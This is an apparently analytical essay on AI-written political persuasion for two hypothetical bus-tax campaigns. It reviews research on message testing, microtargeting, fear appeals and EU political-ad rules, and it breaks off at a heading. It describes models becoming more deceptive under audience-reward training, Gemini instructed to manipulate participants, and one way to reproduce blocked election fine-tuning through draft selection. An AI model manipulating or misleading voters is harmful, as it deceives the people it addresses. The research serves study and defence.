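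Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, removed the difference in format by having people and chatbots hold the same kind of text conversation. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters. The debaters trailed by 4.1 points after they had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, and professional canvassers trailed by 5.9 points.

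The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. An ad's length is fixed whoever writes it, so the finding is more relevant to campaigns that run texting bots than to request (b).

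The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. Making a small gift just after a conversation is quite different from voting weeks later, but the result shows that the AI's effect wasn't limited to questionnaire answers.

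### From survey effects to votes

Most of the persuasive effect fades within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. A bus campaign that reached voters in the last week before an election would lose less of its effect than one that reached them in the spring.

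Getting people's attention is harder. Survey participants talk about politics because a researcher pays them to, and few people would otherwise. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted into a conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

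The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by about 1 point, with a margin of error that includes zero. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just detectable, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered an argument about basic income, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to prompt one. People who did encounter an argument moved only slightly more, probably because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained discussion. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to keep using it.

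Texting campaigns have a similar problem, since they produce about one conversation per hundred voters or texts. If each conversation moved support by ten points, the average shift among everyone contacted would be a tenth of a point. An ad with a much smaller effect on each viewer could raise average support more if most of the town saw it. The half-point differences in request (b) therefore deserve as much attention as the large effects of conversations, especially since a campaign can repeat the selection every week.

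### How the loop can select for falsehood

The loop selects whatever raises the score. Suppose four of the twenty versions falsely say that a bus route will close if the measure fails, and that this claim adds one point to an ad's effect. In the test with 2,500 people per version, one of those four would score highest about 57% of the time, compared with 20% if the claim added nothing. This could happen without anyone intending it, if the assistant made a mistake in four drafts and the campaign looked only at the scores.

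Whether falsehoods make messages more persuasive is uncertain. For their 2025 conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With open-weight Llama models, this made the conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. With more advanced models, the gain in persuasion was only about 0.6 points, possibly because their candidate replies were too alike to offer much choice.

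Instructions could reduce accuracy much more than selection did. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, the chatbot made 22 checkable claims per conversation and about 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of under six claims and 16% across all conditions.

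The false claims were probably a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Models that state more facts tend to persuade better, but they also get more of those facts wrong when they try to include more. A loop that favours the replies with the most claims could therefore increase errors even if it doesn't select for them directly. There is less scope for this in a short ad, which has room for only one or two claims. It may also depend on the model. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction and found no overall benefit. It helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11.

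Campaigns can't rely on audiences to catch inaccurate claims during message testing. In the 2026 experiments against human persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with participants' sense that their partner had lied (r = 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly linked to persuasion. If voters react to both in the same way, a campaign can't tell from their reactions alone that a message is inaccurate.

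In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when models learn directly from audience reactions. They gave two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the biographies of 1,024 real congressional candidates. For each candidate, a model wrote two campaign statements, and twenty simulated voters, each a different character played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning statements. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the voters' comments.

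On a fresh set of candidates, the trained models beat their original versions in 52% to 55% of comparisons. They also produced more disinformation, despite instructions to stay truthful. A separate model, GPT-4o, labeled about 7% of Qwen's statements as containing disinformation, up from 5.7% before training, and 6.4% of Llama's, up from 5.1%. Populist rhetoric increased too. In one example, the description of a candidate changed from a "defender of our Constitution" to someone standing against the radical left's assault on it.

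The paper's abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the two figures come from different models. The model with the 22.3% rise gained only 2.4 points in vote share. That rise is also relative, equal to about 1.3 more statements containing disinformation per hundred. Populism is a poor measure of harm here, since a candidate may sincerely believe that the other party threatens the Constitution, and voters can judge that claim for themselves.

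A larger problem is that the voters were simulated. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described by traits such as age, education and income instead of by biographies, populism still rose but disinformation did not change on average. They tested whether the gains carried over to real people only for sales pitches, not election statements, and participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. Real voters might hear a rebuttal from the other campaign or know that the bus in question still runs. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize invented facts, though the evidence from conversations gives some reason to doubt that they would do so often.

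Simulated voters are nonetheless attractive to a small campaign, because fifty thousand simulated answers cost far less than fifty thousand real ones. A campaign that used them would be optimizing for one model's predictions of how voters respond, including its bias toward certain prose styles, and would have no real responses to check those predictions against. Developers can block some of this optimization. For example, OpenAI's system rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o mini on the election task. But a campaign can get much of the same effect without training a model, by asking for twenty drafts and keeping the one the simulated voters rate highest.

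### What the assistant can do

The assistant should settle the facts before testing begins. For request (b), it can work with the campaign to list its factual claims and attach a source to each, such as the transit budget, the draft route map or the text of the measure. The twenty versions can then differ in their opening, tone, examples and order, but every factual claim should come from the list. The assistant should do the same for the campaign against the tax, using the same map and budget.

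Checking the versions before testing them does little harm to an honest campaign. If four of the twenty versions fail the check and the campaign tests the other sixteen, the expected gain falls from 0.42 points to 0.39, and the assistant can write four replacements in a few seconds. The campaign loses more if the false claim does win votes, but it isn't entitled to the assistant's help in winning them that way. Checking after the test is harder because the campaign has already paid for the survey and may have learned that its false version leads by two points, which makes it tempting to excuse the wording.

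The assistant still needs to check each winner against the original list, because small edits add up over several rounds. "Route 7 could lose its funding" may become "Route 7 will lose its funding" in the second round and "They're cancelling Route 7" in the third. The assistant should also consider what a reader would come to believe. For example, the statement that Route 7 has no guaranteed funding after June could be true, but it will mislead readers if the same is true of every route every year.

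Some claims will have no source. Suppose the opponents want to say that the tax will cost the average household $300 a year. If neither the campaign nor the assistant can find a basis for the number, the assistant should tell the campaign and offer a version without it. If it leaves the figure out without explanation, someone on the staff may put it back. It should be equally open about figures it supplied itself, since about a fifth of the models' claims in the 2025 experiments were inaccurate.

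The assistant should also report the results honestly to the campaign. If the winning version leads the average by 2.1 points in the test described earlier, the assistant should explain that the real advantage is probably nearer 0.4 points, and it might suggest retesting the top few versions with more people. When the assistant writes ads, reads the scores and rewrites the ads on its own, it should stop before publication and show a staff member the final wording and any claims it could not support.

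## Tailoring messages to groups and individuals

The test in request (b) finds one ad to show the whole town. In request (c), each bus campaign wants a version for renters, another for retirees, and letters that draw on what the campaign knows about particular voters. Whether an assistant should write these messages depends on what data the campaign uses and whether it tells one group something it would not want another to hear.

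### Four kinds of tailoring

The simplest kind of tailoring is choosing which issue to raise with each group. The campaign for the tax might tell renters about late-night buses from the restaurant district and tell retirees about the stop outside the clinic. Both claims can be true and come from the same public plan. The campaign needs only a rough idea of who lives where.

A campaign can also keep its argument and change the wording. It might shorten a leaflet for a text message, remove the slang from a version for older readers, or translate it into Spanish, in which case recipients can usually guess why they got the Spanish version.

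Matching a message to an inferred personality is harder for readers to notice. The campaign estimates a trait from what people read, post or click, then words the message to fit it. Much of the research concerns openness to experience, one of five traits in a common psychological model. People high in openness, who look for new experiences, might get an ad about a bold new bus network, while people low in it, who prefer familiar ones, might get an ad about keeping the buses the town has always had.

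Finally, a campaign can tailor a message to a named person, using her street, voting history or past donations from a data file. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* uses "microtargeting" for both this and group targeting, but it distinguishes information that identifies someone, such as a home address, from characteristics that people share, such as a postcode. Even an accurate letter to a named person can reveal something private to whoever opens it, whereas a mistake about a postcode produces an irrelevant leaflet.

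### When a tailored message works better

Suppose the campaign for the tax has two messages and an audience that is half renters and half retirees. The table shows how many points each message adds to support.

| | Renters | Retirees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A for everyone | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Message B for everyone | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| A for renters, B for retirees | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

Matching gains a full point because the two groups rank the messages differently. If A worked better than B in both groups, the campaign should send A to everyone, even if renters were much easier to persuade than retirees. Translation is the extreme case. Spanish and English leaflets are each useless to people who read only the other language, so the campaign doesn't need a survey to know who should get which.

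For most messages, the campaign does need a test. Suppose it shows each message to 1,250 renters and 1,250 retirees, and opinion is evenly split. Within each group, the measured difference between A and B has a sampling error of about 2 points, which is as large as the real difference. The campaign will choose the wrong message for a group about 16% of the time, and its expected average will fall from 3.5 points to 3.2. If it divides the same 5,000 people into twenty smaller groups that differ just as sharply, the error grows to 6.3 points. It will choose correctly only 62% of the time and average 2.7 points, hardly better than if it sent everyone the same message.

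A two-point difference is also a generous assumption, because most ads differ little in their effects. If each group preferred its own message by only half a point, the campaign could expect to gain about 0.05 points by using the survey of renters and retirees to match messages to groups. Finer targeting therefore justifies its cost only if it reveals larger differences between people.

### What the experiments found

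Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested this kind of matching with real responses. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* reports that they first showed video ads about an immigration bill or universal basic income to more than 23,000 people in 2022. They used the results to train a model that predicted which ad would work best on whom. More than 5,000 new participants then each saw the ad the model chose for them, the best single ad from the first phase, a random ad, or only basic information about the policy.

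Choosing an ad by one characteristic, such as party affiliation, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. If the best single ad moved support by two points, for example, ads chosen this way would move it by 3.4. Using up to four characteristics added no further benefit. The benefit varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign.

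In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) asked GPT-4 to write a message for each person instead of choosing among existing ads. Their 8,587 American participants reported ten attributes, including age, occupation, religion and party. Some then read a 200-word argument GPT-4 had tailored to between one and nine of these attributes. Others read a generic argument, one tailored to the wrong attributes, or nothing. The arguments were about digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO and renewable energy.

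Across the four issues, tailored messages raised agreement by 4.83 points and generic ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.226). The tailored messages did significantly worse on China and NATO, and giving GPT-4 more attributes to tailor to did not clearly help. Messages written for the wrong kind of person raised agreement by 3.12 points, about half as much as the generic ones. A campaign with an out-of-date voter file might therefore do better to send generic messages.

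The two results are less contradictory than they look. Tappin and colleagues knew how thousands of people had responded to each ad, whereas GPT-4 had to predict without such data what would appeal to, say, a religious Democrat in her fifties. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that its predictions may have been wrong or based on stereotypes, and that the best argument for a policy may depend little on who reads it.

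*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) came to a similar conclusion from two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 participants and one on schools with 1,819. GPT-4 gave each person in the treatment groups a generic message, a tailored message or one of two kinds of six-turn conversation. All four treatments moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and tailoring had no clear advantage. But the experiments could reliably detect only differences of two points or more, so they could easily have missed a one-point gain like the one in the bus example. The tailored and generic messages also made much the same core arguments in different styles, so the experiments are better evidence about adapting tone than about choosing which issue to raise.

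Studies of personality are more favourable to targeting, but they use a different measure. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) asked British participants to rate how persuasive they found ten political ads. The first two studies, with 440 and about 800 people, used real Facebook ads. People gave slightly higher ratings to ads that suited their own level of openness. For each standard deviation of mismatch between ad and reader, the rating fell by 0.07 or 0.08 on a five-point scale. When ChatGPT rewrote the ads for people high or low in openness, the effect shrank to 0.03. With the older GPT-3 it was 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero.

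Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects add up. In their simulation, a good personality match led 2,490 more people in every 100,000 to rate an ad above the midpoint of the scale. They cite a moderate correlation (r = 0.41) between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions, but a reader can admire an ad for the bus tax and still vote against it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes charity experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect their donations.

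In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) replicated the ratings result in three studies with 666, 432 and 669 participants. They selected people from the top and bottom 30% for openness, so the effect would probably be smaller for the average voter. Before some of the matched ads, a pop-up warned that the ad appeared to be written in a style tailored to the reader, but this made no meaningful difference to the ratings.

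Even where personality matching works, choosing a better ad may matter more. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford replotted data from a study of personalised ads and found that the choice of ad made far more difference than whether it was personalised. On that evidence, a bus campaign with a limited survey budget should look for a good message before trying to match messages to personalities.

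Most of these results come from models released in 2023 or earlier, and Hackenburg and Margetts expected later ones to tailor better. Tailoring may also work better in conversation than in a single message. Carrella and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 used people's personal information to debate them. The odds that participants changed their opinion were 81.7% higher than when they debated another person. GPT-4 also beat the human debaters without that information, though by much less, so part of its advantage came from general skill. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization added little in their 2025 conversations. Current models may be better at tailoring, but these experiments give no reason to assume that they can find a uniquely persuasive argument for every voter.

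### Objections to targeting

The privacy objection applies even if the message persuades nobody. Carrella and colleagues point out that people rarely agree to this use of their data, and that the data can reveal things they would rather keep private, such as their sexual orientation. A campaign may not need to collect the sensitive fact itself. According to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), language models can infer someone's political preferences from a single tweet. An assistant that sorts a list of voters by what their posts suggest about them can therefore create private information that nobody gave the campaign.

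Contradictory promises are a different kind of problem. Suppose the plan can open only one new route in the first year, but the campaign for the tax tells both downtown renters and retirees on the hill that theirs will be first. Each leaflet looks reasonable alone. Opponents can't challenge a promise they never see, and neither group can compare what it heard with what the other did. Telling renters about night buses and retirees about the clinic is only a difference in emphasis, because the campaign has promised both groups the same plan.

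Targeting also leaves some voters out. Every campaign with a budget does this, and door-to-door volunteers have always passed over the houses they thought hopeless. But if both campaigns use similar data, they may both skip the same people, such as renters who move often and seldom vote. Discouraging people from voting is much worse than ignoring them. Carrella and colleagues mention the allegation that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign tried to keep African-American voters at home with ads reminding them of Hillary Clinton's past remarks.

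The last objection is that targeting can exploit people's traits. The experiments on openness don't settle this, because a taste for novelty is hardly a weakness. Any tactful speaker would give a cautious audience a cautious argument. Frightening people who panic easily does exploit a weakness, and a small average effect wouldn't be very reassuring, because the harm would be concentrated among the few people who were most susceptible.

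The pop-up studies bear on the earlier question of whether a message would fail if its audience knew how it worked. Ads matched to readers' openness seem to pass that test, since readers who knew about the matching found them just as persuasive. But those readers had consented to take part in a study. Simchon and colleagues cite other research in which ads became much less effective when people learned that the advertiser had used outside data or inferences without permission. People may object more to how a campaign learned about them than to the wording it chose as a result.

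### The case for targeting

Most political messages are irrelevant to most voters. A woman who rides Route 7 wants to know what will happen to Route 7, and she may throw away a leaflet about the whole network before she finds the part about her route. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) defends personalised ads on these grounds and adds that online ads give candidates a cost-effective way to reach people. Meta earns money from such ads, but campaigners without that interest agree with part of the argument. In Dachwitz's *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* (2026), German campaign workers say they miss being able to advertise only within a candidate's constituency, and that paid ads had helped them reach people outside their own bubble.

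The saving matters most to small campaigns. If a council candidate can pay for only 2,000 leaflets, it makes sense to tailor them to her district. But every version still costs money to deliver, so a wealthy campaign may gain more from tailoring than she does.

Speakers of minority languages perhaps have the strongest claim to tailored messages. A campaign that writes only in the majority language excludes them, and an assistant can translate its messages at almost no cost. The assistant should ask a fluent speaker to check the translation, because few people on the staff may be able to spot a mistranslated promise.

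The campaign can provide many of these benefits without personal data. It can post a notice about Route 7 at the route's stops and print both languages on every leaflet. Some supporters of broad messages also value voters seeing political messages by accident. Kasimir Heldmann of the Berlin Greens told Dachwitz that right-wing voters should have to see left-wing posters and vice versa.

### The EU's rules on political ads

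The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) restricts targeting without banning it, and acknowledges that targeting can help inform citizens. It covers paid and in-house messages from political actors, and messages from anyone else that are designed and likely to influence a vote or legislation. It doesn't cover opinions people express in a personal capacity.

The consent rules in Article 18 apply to online political ads that use personal data to decide who sees them. The organisation that controls the data must have collected it from the person concerned, which rules out lists bought from brokers. The person must also have given explicit consent to the use of their data for political advertising, separately from any other consent. Someone who refuses must still be able to use the online service.

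The Regulation bans profiling in online political ads that uses especially sensitive data, such as health, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation or political opinions, even with consent. The ban covers inferences, so a campaign can't target a voter by guessing her religion from the pages she visits. It would also cover party affiliation, the kind of single characteristic that worked well for Tappin and colleagues. Campaigns also can't target people they know to be at least a year below the voting age.

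Parties and non-profit groups may still write to their members, former members and subscribers using the data these people provided. But this exemption doesn't apply if the group uses personal data to select among them. For example, a bus campaign in the EU could send its newsletter to every subscriber, but it couldn't rely on the exemption to send a special edition only to subscribers it believes are anxious.

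The transparency rules cover print as well as online ads. Each ad must carry a label that identifies it as political, names the sponsor and states whether the campaign targeted it. It must also include or point to a notice with details such as the amount spent, the source of the money and the vote it concerns. For targeted online ads, the notice must explain which groups the campaign chose, what categories of data it used and whether it used AI to target or deliver the ad. Since the pop-up warnings failed, these notices may be less useful to the people who see the ads than to journalists and opponents, who can use them to compare messages.

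That comparison is still difficult. The rules have applied in full since 10 October 2025, but the public archive of online ads opened only on 12 October 2026, as a voluntary pilot, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). By then, the largest platforms had left the market. Meta stopped accepting political, electoral and social issue ads in the EU on 6 October 2025, blaming unworkable requirements and legal uncertainty, and Google also withdrew. Politicians can still post on the platforms but can't pay to reach more people.

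The withdrawal has been incomplete. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found politicians' ads still running in Ireland, and Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systemic failures to enforce platform rules during Hungary's election in April. German campaigns moved money to posters, events, cinemas and regional newspapers. One analyst told Dachwitz that Saxony-Anhalt had 40,000 more election posters than at its previous election, and that new parties accounted for only part of the increase.

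Critics disagree about whether to blame lawmakers or the companies. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) argues that lawmakers should have limited themselves to transparency and checks on advertisers. The group, which tracks online political ads, calculates that the far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of political ad spending on the major platforms before Germany's 2025 election, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. The ban therefore mainly deprived the AfD's rivals of a tool, and it left in place the feeds that reward emotional posts. Dachwitz's commentary *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* (2026) blames the companies for banning the ads when they could have followed the rules.

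The spending figures show who lost the use of political ads, but not how many votes those ads won. Since most political ads have small effects, removing them probably had a small effect too and is unlikely to have decided an election. The loss of transparency is easier to establish. Meta's public ad library used to show who had paid for an ad and whom it targeted, and nobody keeps a comparable record of what parties say in unpaid posts and private messages.

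The Regulation would matter for the bus campaigns only if their vote took place in the EU. Article 18 would then apply to targeted online ads but not to printed letters, which general data protection law would cover. The Regulation also counts preparing a message as political advertising. It is less clear whether this makes a developer responsible when its assistant drafts the ad.

### What to do with request (c)

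The assistant should write the renter and retiree versions for both campaigns. Housing and age are relevant to how people use buses and pay taxes, and the campaigns can choose these audiences without private information about individuals. A developer could ban targeted political messages altogether, as some did before repealing their bans, but a ban broad enough to cover these leaflets would block useful outreach and prevent little harm.

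Whether the assistant should help could depend on what each version says. The campaign for the tax can't truthfully tell renters that homeowners will pay for the buses, because renters pay sales tax too. The opponents can tell retirees on fixed incomes that their shopping will cost more, but they can't include food in that claim if the measure exempts groceries.

For messages to named voters, the most important facts are what the campaign knows about them and how it found out. The table applies where campaigns may lawfully use the voter roll.

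| What the campaign knows | Where it came from | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and nearest stop | Voter roll and route map | Write the letter |
| A question about evening buses | The voter emailed the campaign | Answer it, by name |
| A probable disability | A data broker's estimate | Leave it out, and describe wheelchair access in every letter on the route |
| A tendency to panic | An analysis of the voter's posts | Decline to use it |

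The third row is the hardest. A voter who uses a wheelchair may be glad to learn that the new buses have ramps, and the campaign may sincerely want to help her. But the campaign's estimate of who uses a wheelchair may be wrong, and if a letter mentioned her disability, she would realize that a stranger had been studying her. Mentioning the ramps in every letter gives her the information without either risk. If she had told the campaign about the wheelchair herself and asked about ramps, the assistant could answer her directly.

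The assistant seldom needs the data file. It can write one letter with blanks for the name, street and route, which the campaign can fill in with ordinary mailing software. If the campaign has already connected its database, the assistant should use only the fields the letter requires. It should not infer religion, health or personality from the other fields, even if the staff member asks only for "the most persuasive version for each person". Experiments so far suggest that an honest campaign would lose little under these limits.

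Before the campaign sends anything, the assistant should check all the versions for promises that can't all be kept, such as telling two neighbourhoods that each will get the new route first. The check should include versions it wrote in earlier sessions, if it has access to them. The assistant can also suggest that the campaign post every version on its website, so that renters can read what the retirees received and opponents can reply to both. A campaign may reasonably decline for lack of time. If it declines because it doesn't want the two groups to see each other's leaflets, the assistant should find out what the leaflets promise before writing any more.

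## Fear, anger and other emotional appeals

In request (d), both bus campaigns want a mailer that plays on older residents' fears. An assistant that refused every such request couldn't help anyone warn the public about a flood, a hospital closure or a bus route that is about to end. Fear of a real danger gives people an accurate sense of their situation and a reason to act. A calm message can mislead them. Suppose the budget has no money for Route 7 after June, and a campaign sends riders a cheerful leaflet to assure them that nothing will change. The riders would be better off with a leaflet that made them afraid of losing the route.

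### What an assistant can check

Most emotions imply a claim about the world. Fear implies a danger, anger implies that someone did wrong, and guilt implies that the reader did wrong. The assistant can identify the claim and look for evidence. For example, if a mailer blames the council for cutting Route 7 to pay for a car park, there should be a record that the council did so.

The intensity of the emotion should also fit the risk, which depends on how severe, likely and imminent the harm is and how many people it would affect. This is a rougher judgment. Losing the only bus to the clinic justifies strong language, but calling people "trapped" is an exaggeration if a van service will still pick them up at home.

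A frightening message should give readers something to do that would reduce the danger. Political messages nearly always suggest a vote, but the vote has to make a difference. If the county has already decided to close Route 7 regardless of the vote, a mailer that urges people to save it by voting yes uses their fear for another purpose.

Finally, the mailing list can show whether the campaign is exploiting a weakness. A campaign has good reason to send a mailer about Route 7 to people who live on it, but not to choose people because they donated after three earlier alarming letters. The request may not include how the campaign built its mailing list, so the assistant may have to ask.

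### Fear and enthusiasm in campaign ads

The best-known experiments on emotion in campaign ads suggest that fear can make voters more thoughtful. For *Striking a Responsive Chord* (2005), Brader recruited 286 adults in Massachusetts during the ten weeks before the 1998 Democratic primary for governor. They thought the study was about television news, and they saw one campaign ad during a break in the broadcast.

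Brader changed the pictures and music but kept the words the same. In the fear experiment, 118 people heard a negative script. *Stoking the Voters' Passions* (Bownds, 2006) quotes a line from it: "A generation of young people is in danger." One group heard the script over plain pictures of local buildings, without music. The other heard it with tense music and grainy images of violence and drug use. The enthusiasm experiment, with 116 people, paired a hopeful script with either the plain pictures or uplifting music and colourful images of children. The table shows what the emotional pictures and music added, in percentage points.

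| Outcome | Fear | Enthusiasm |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the ad's candidate | +26 | −10 (not significant) |
| Kept the same preference | −8 (not significant) | +16 |
| Definitely intended to vote | +8 (not significant) | +29 |
| Remembered a related news story | +21 | −13 (borderline) |

Frightened viewers paid more attention to related news and relied less on their prior preferences. In Brader's model of how people chose, those preferences accounted for 21% of the combined influences without fear cues and 2% with them. Views of the candidates' positions and character mattered more when the cues were present. Enthusiasm had nearly the opposite effect. It made people more eager to vote but also more attached to the candidate they already liked. A developer that restricted appeals to fear but not appeals to hope would therefore not necessarily make the electorate more reflective.

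It is less comforting that the fear ads helped whichever candidate sponsored them, even though their pictures of drug use contained no information about which candidate would deal with drugs better. Brader made identical ads for both candidates and switched only the names. Fear may have prompted viewers to reconsider, but they did so just after hearing one side's case.

The numbers are also imprecise because there were so few participants. The 26-point effect is compatible with anything from about 10 to 42 points, and the 29-point effect on voting with anything from about 1 to 57. Brader warns that experiments like these are good at showing what causes what but not how large an effect would be in a real campaign. In the archive of 617 campaign ads described earlier, an appeal to anger did not reliably predict that an ad would work. But Grüning and Schubert (2022) report in *Emotional Campaigning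 in Politics* that both anger and feeling moved by an ad motivated people to support the candidate.

In Brader's study, the same script had different effects with different pictures, so an assistant should ask what images a campaign plans to use. If it checks only the text of a mailer, it could approve accurate sentences that end up beside a photograph of an old woman lying on her kitchen floor.

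### Outrage and sharing

Campaigns that rely on social media often want supporters to share their messages, and many believe that outrage helps. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, using 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that appear in both a dictionary of moral terms and a dictionary of emotional terms. Tech Policy Press' *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook, Twitter* gives "evil", "shame" and "punish" as examples. Each additional word of this kind was associated with about 20% more retweets.

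Negative words did not always help. In the tweets about same-sex marriage, they were associated with 13% fewer retweets, while positive moral-emotional words were associated with almost twice as many. On gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words increased sharing more among people who agreed with the author's politics than among opponents, so a campaign trying to reach undecided voters would gain less from them.

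Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, applied the method to six other collections of tweets and found the effect in only two. They also counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. Higher counts predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and the counts were better predictors than moral-emotional words in five. The letters presumably don't cause people to share tweets, but large collections of social media data contain many accidental correlations, and the original finding might have been one of them.

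Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) responded in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* with a preregistered replication on 849,266 messages, which found a 15% increase in sharing per word. When they combined 27 studies from five laboratories, the estimate was 12%, with a range of 6% to 19%. This makes it unlikely that the original correlation was a fluke. But more data of the same kind can't show that the words cause the sharing, because angry words tend to appear in tweets about news that would have spread anyway.

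The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025), an early report on work in progress, reanalysed nine of the disputed collections using a language model instead of a dictionary to detect moral language. The association was significant in seven and often much larger. In tweets about COVID-19, moral language was associated with 3.35 times as many retweets when detected by the language model and 1.15 times as many when detected by a dictionary. But the language model matched human judgments of which tweets were moral only slightly more often than the dictionaries did (72% of the time, compared with 68% to 70%).

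Even if outrage spreads a message, the campaign may not gain much. Dolan (2025), in *Moral outrage spreads petitions online*, describes a study of over a million posts linking to Change.org petitions, in which outrage attracted attention but not always signatures. Outrage may also harm everyone else. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, found that people overestimate how outraged others are, which leads them to believe political groups are more hostile to each other than they are. If a campaign asks for an angrier post, the assistant can write one about a real grievance, but it should not claim that the whole town is furious without evidence.

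### Manipulative techniques and their effects

Google DeepMind has run the largest experiments on manipulative appeals by a language model. It published its first results with the Gemini 3 Pro model in November 2025 and a fuller account in March 2026. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques (its propensity) separately from how much it changes people's beliefs or behaviour (its efficacy). They argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it tries to get around their reasoning.

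The experiments had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. In the policy experiments, people rated a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition, and then either discussed it with Gemini or read cards that favoured one side. Gemini had hidden instructions to argue for one side. One version required manipulative techniques, while another prohibited deceiving people or inventing misinformation.

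A second language model searched Gemini's replies for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and unfairly blaming a group. An appeal to fear counted only if it exaggerated or invented a danger, so an accurate warning would not count. With the manipulative instructions, 30.3% of replies contained at least one technique, compared with 8.8% with the other version. Among people who began on the opposite side, about 49% changed sides after talking to the manipulative version, 46% after talking to the other version and 31% after reading the cards. The difference between the two versions could easily be chance.

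The model therefore gained little or nothing by using over three times as many manipulative replies. Conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs. This doesn't prove that such appeals backfire, since Gemini may have used them on people who were already resisting. Blaming a group and casting doubt on sources such as the news were associated with more belief change. Google DeepMind (2026) says that the link between particular tactics and harm needs further research.

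The distinction matters for request (d) because an assistant can examine the techniques in a mailer but will never see how the mailer affects the people who open it, so any rule it follows has to be about technique. Some techniques are hard to identify, however. The model that searched Gemini's replies was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set made up mostly of borderline ones. On a small sample of the borderline examples, experts and laypeople agreed no more often than they would have by chance. An assistant therefore has a weaker reason to refuse a mailer because its tone seems excessive than because it falsely says the bus is closing.

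Akbulut and colleagues tested a model that manipulates the person it is talking to, and explicitly excluded using AI to write manipulative material for someone else's campaign. It would be risky to assume that their results apply to such material. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six leading models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, from negotiations to longer agentic tasks. The models that manipulated most in one setting were generally not the ones that manipulated most in another (the average rank correlation was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order every time). A developer that wants to know whether its assistant will write dishonest mailers therefore has to test it on that task.

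### False urgency in fundraising emails

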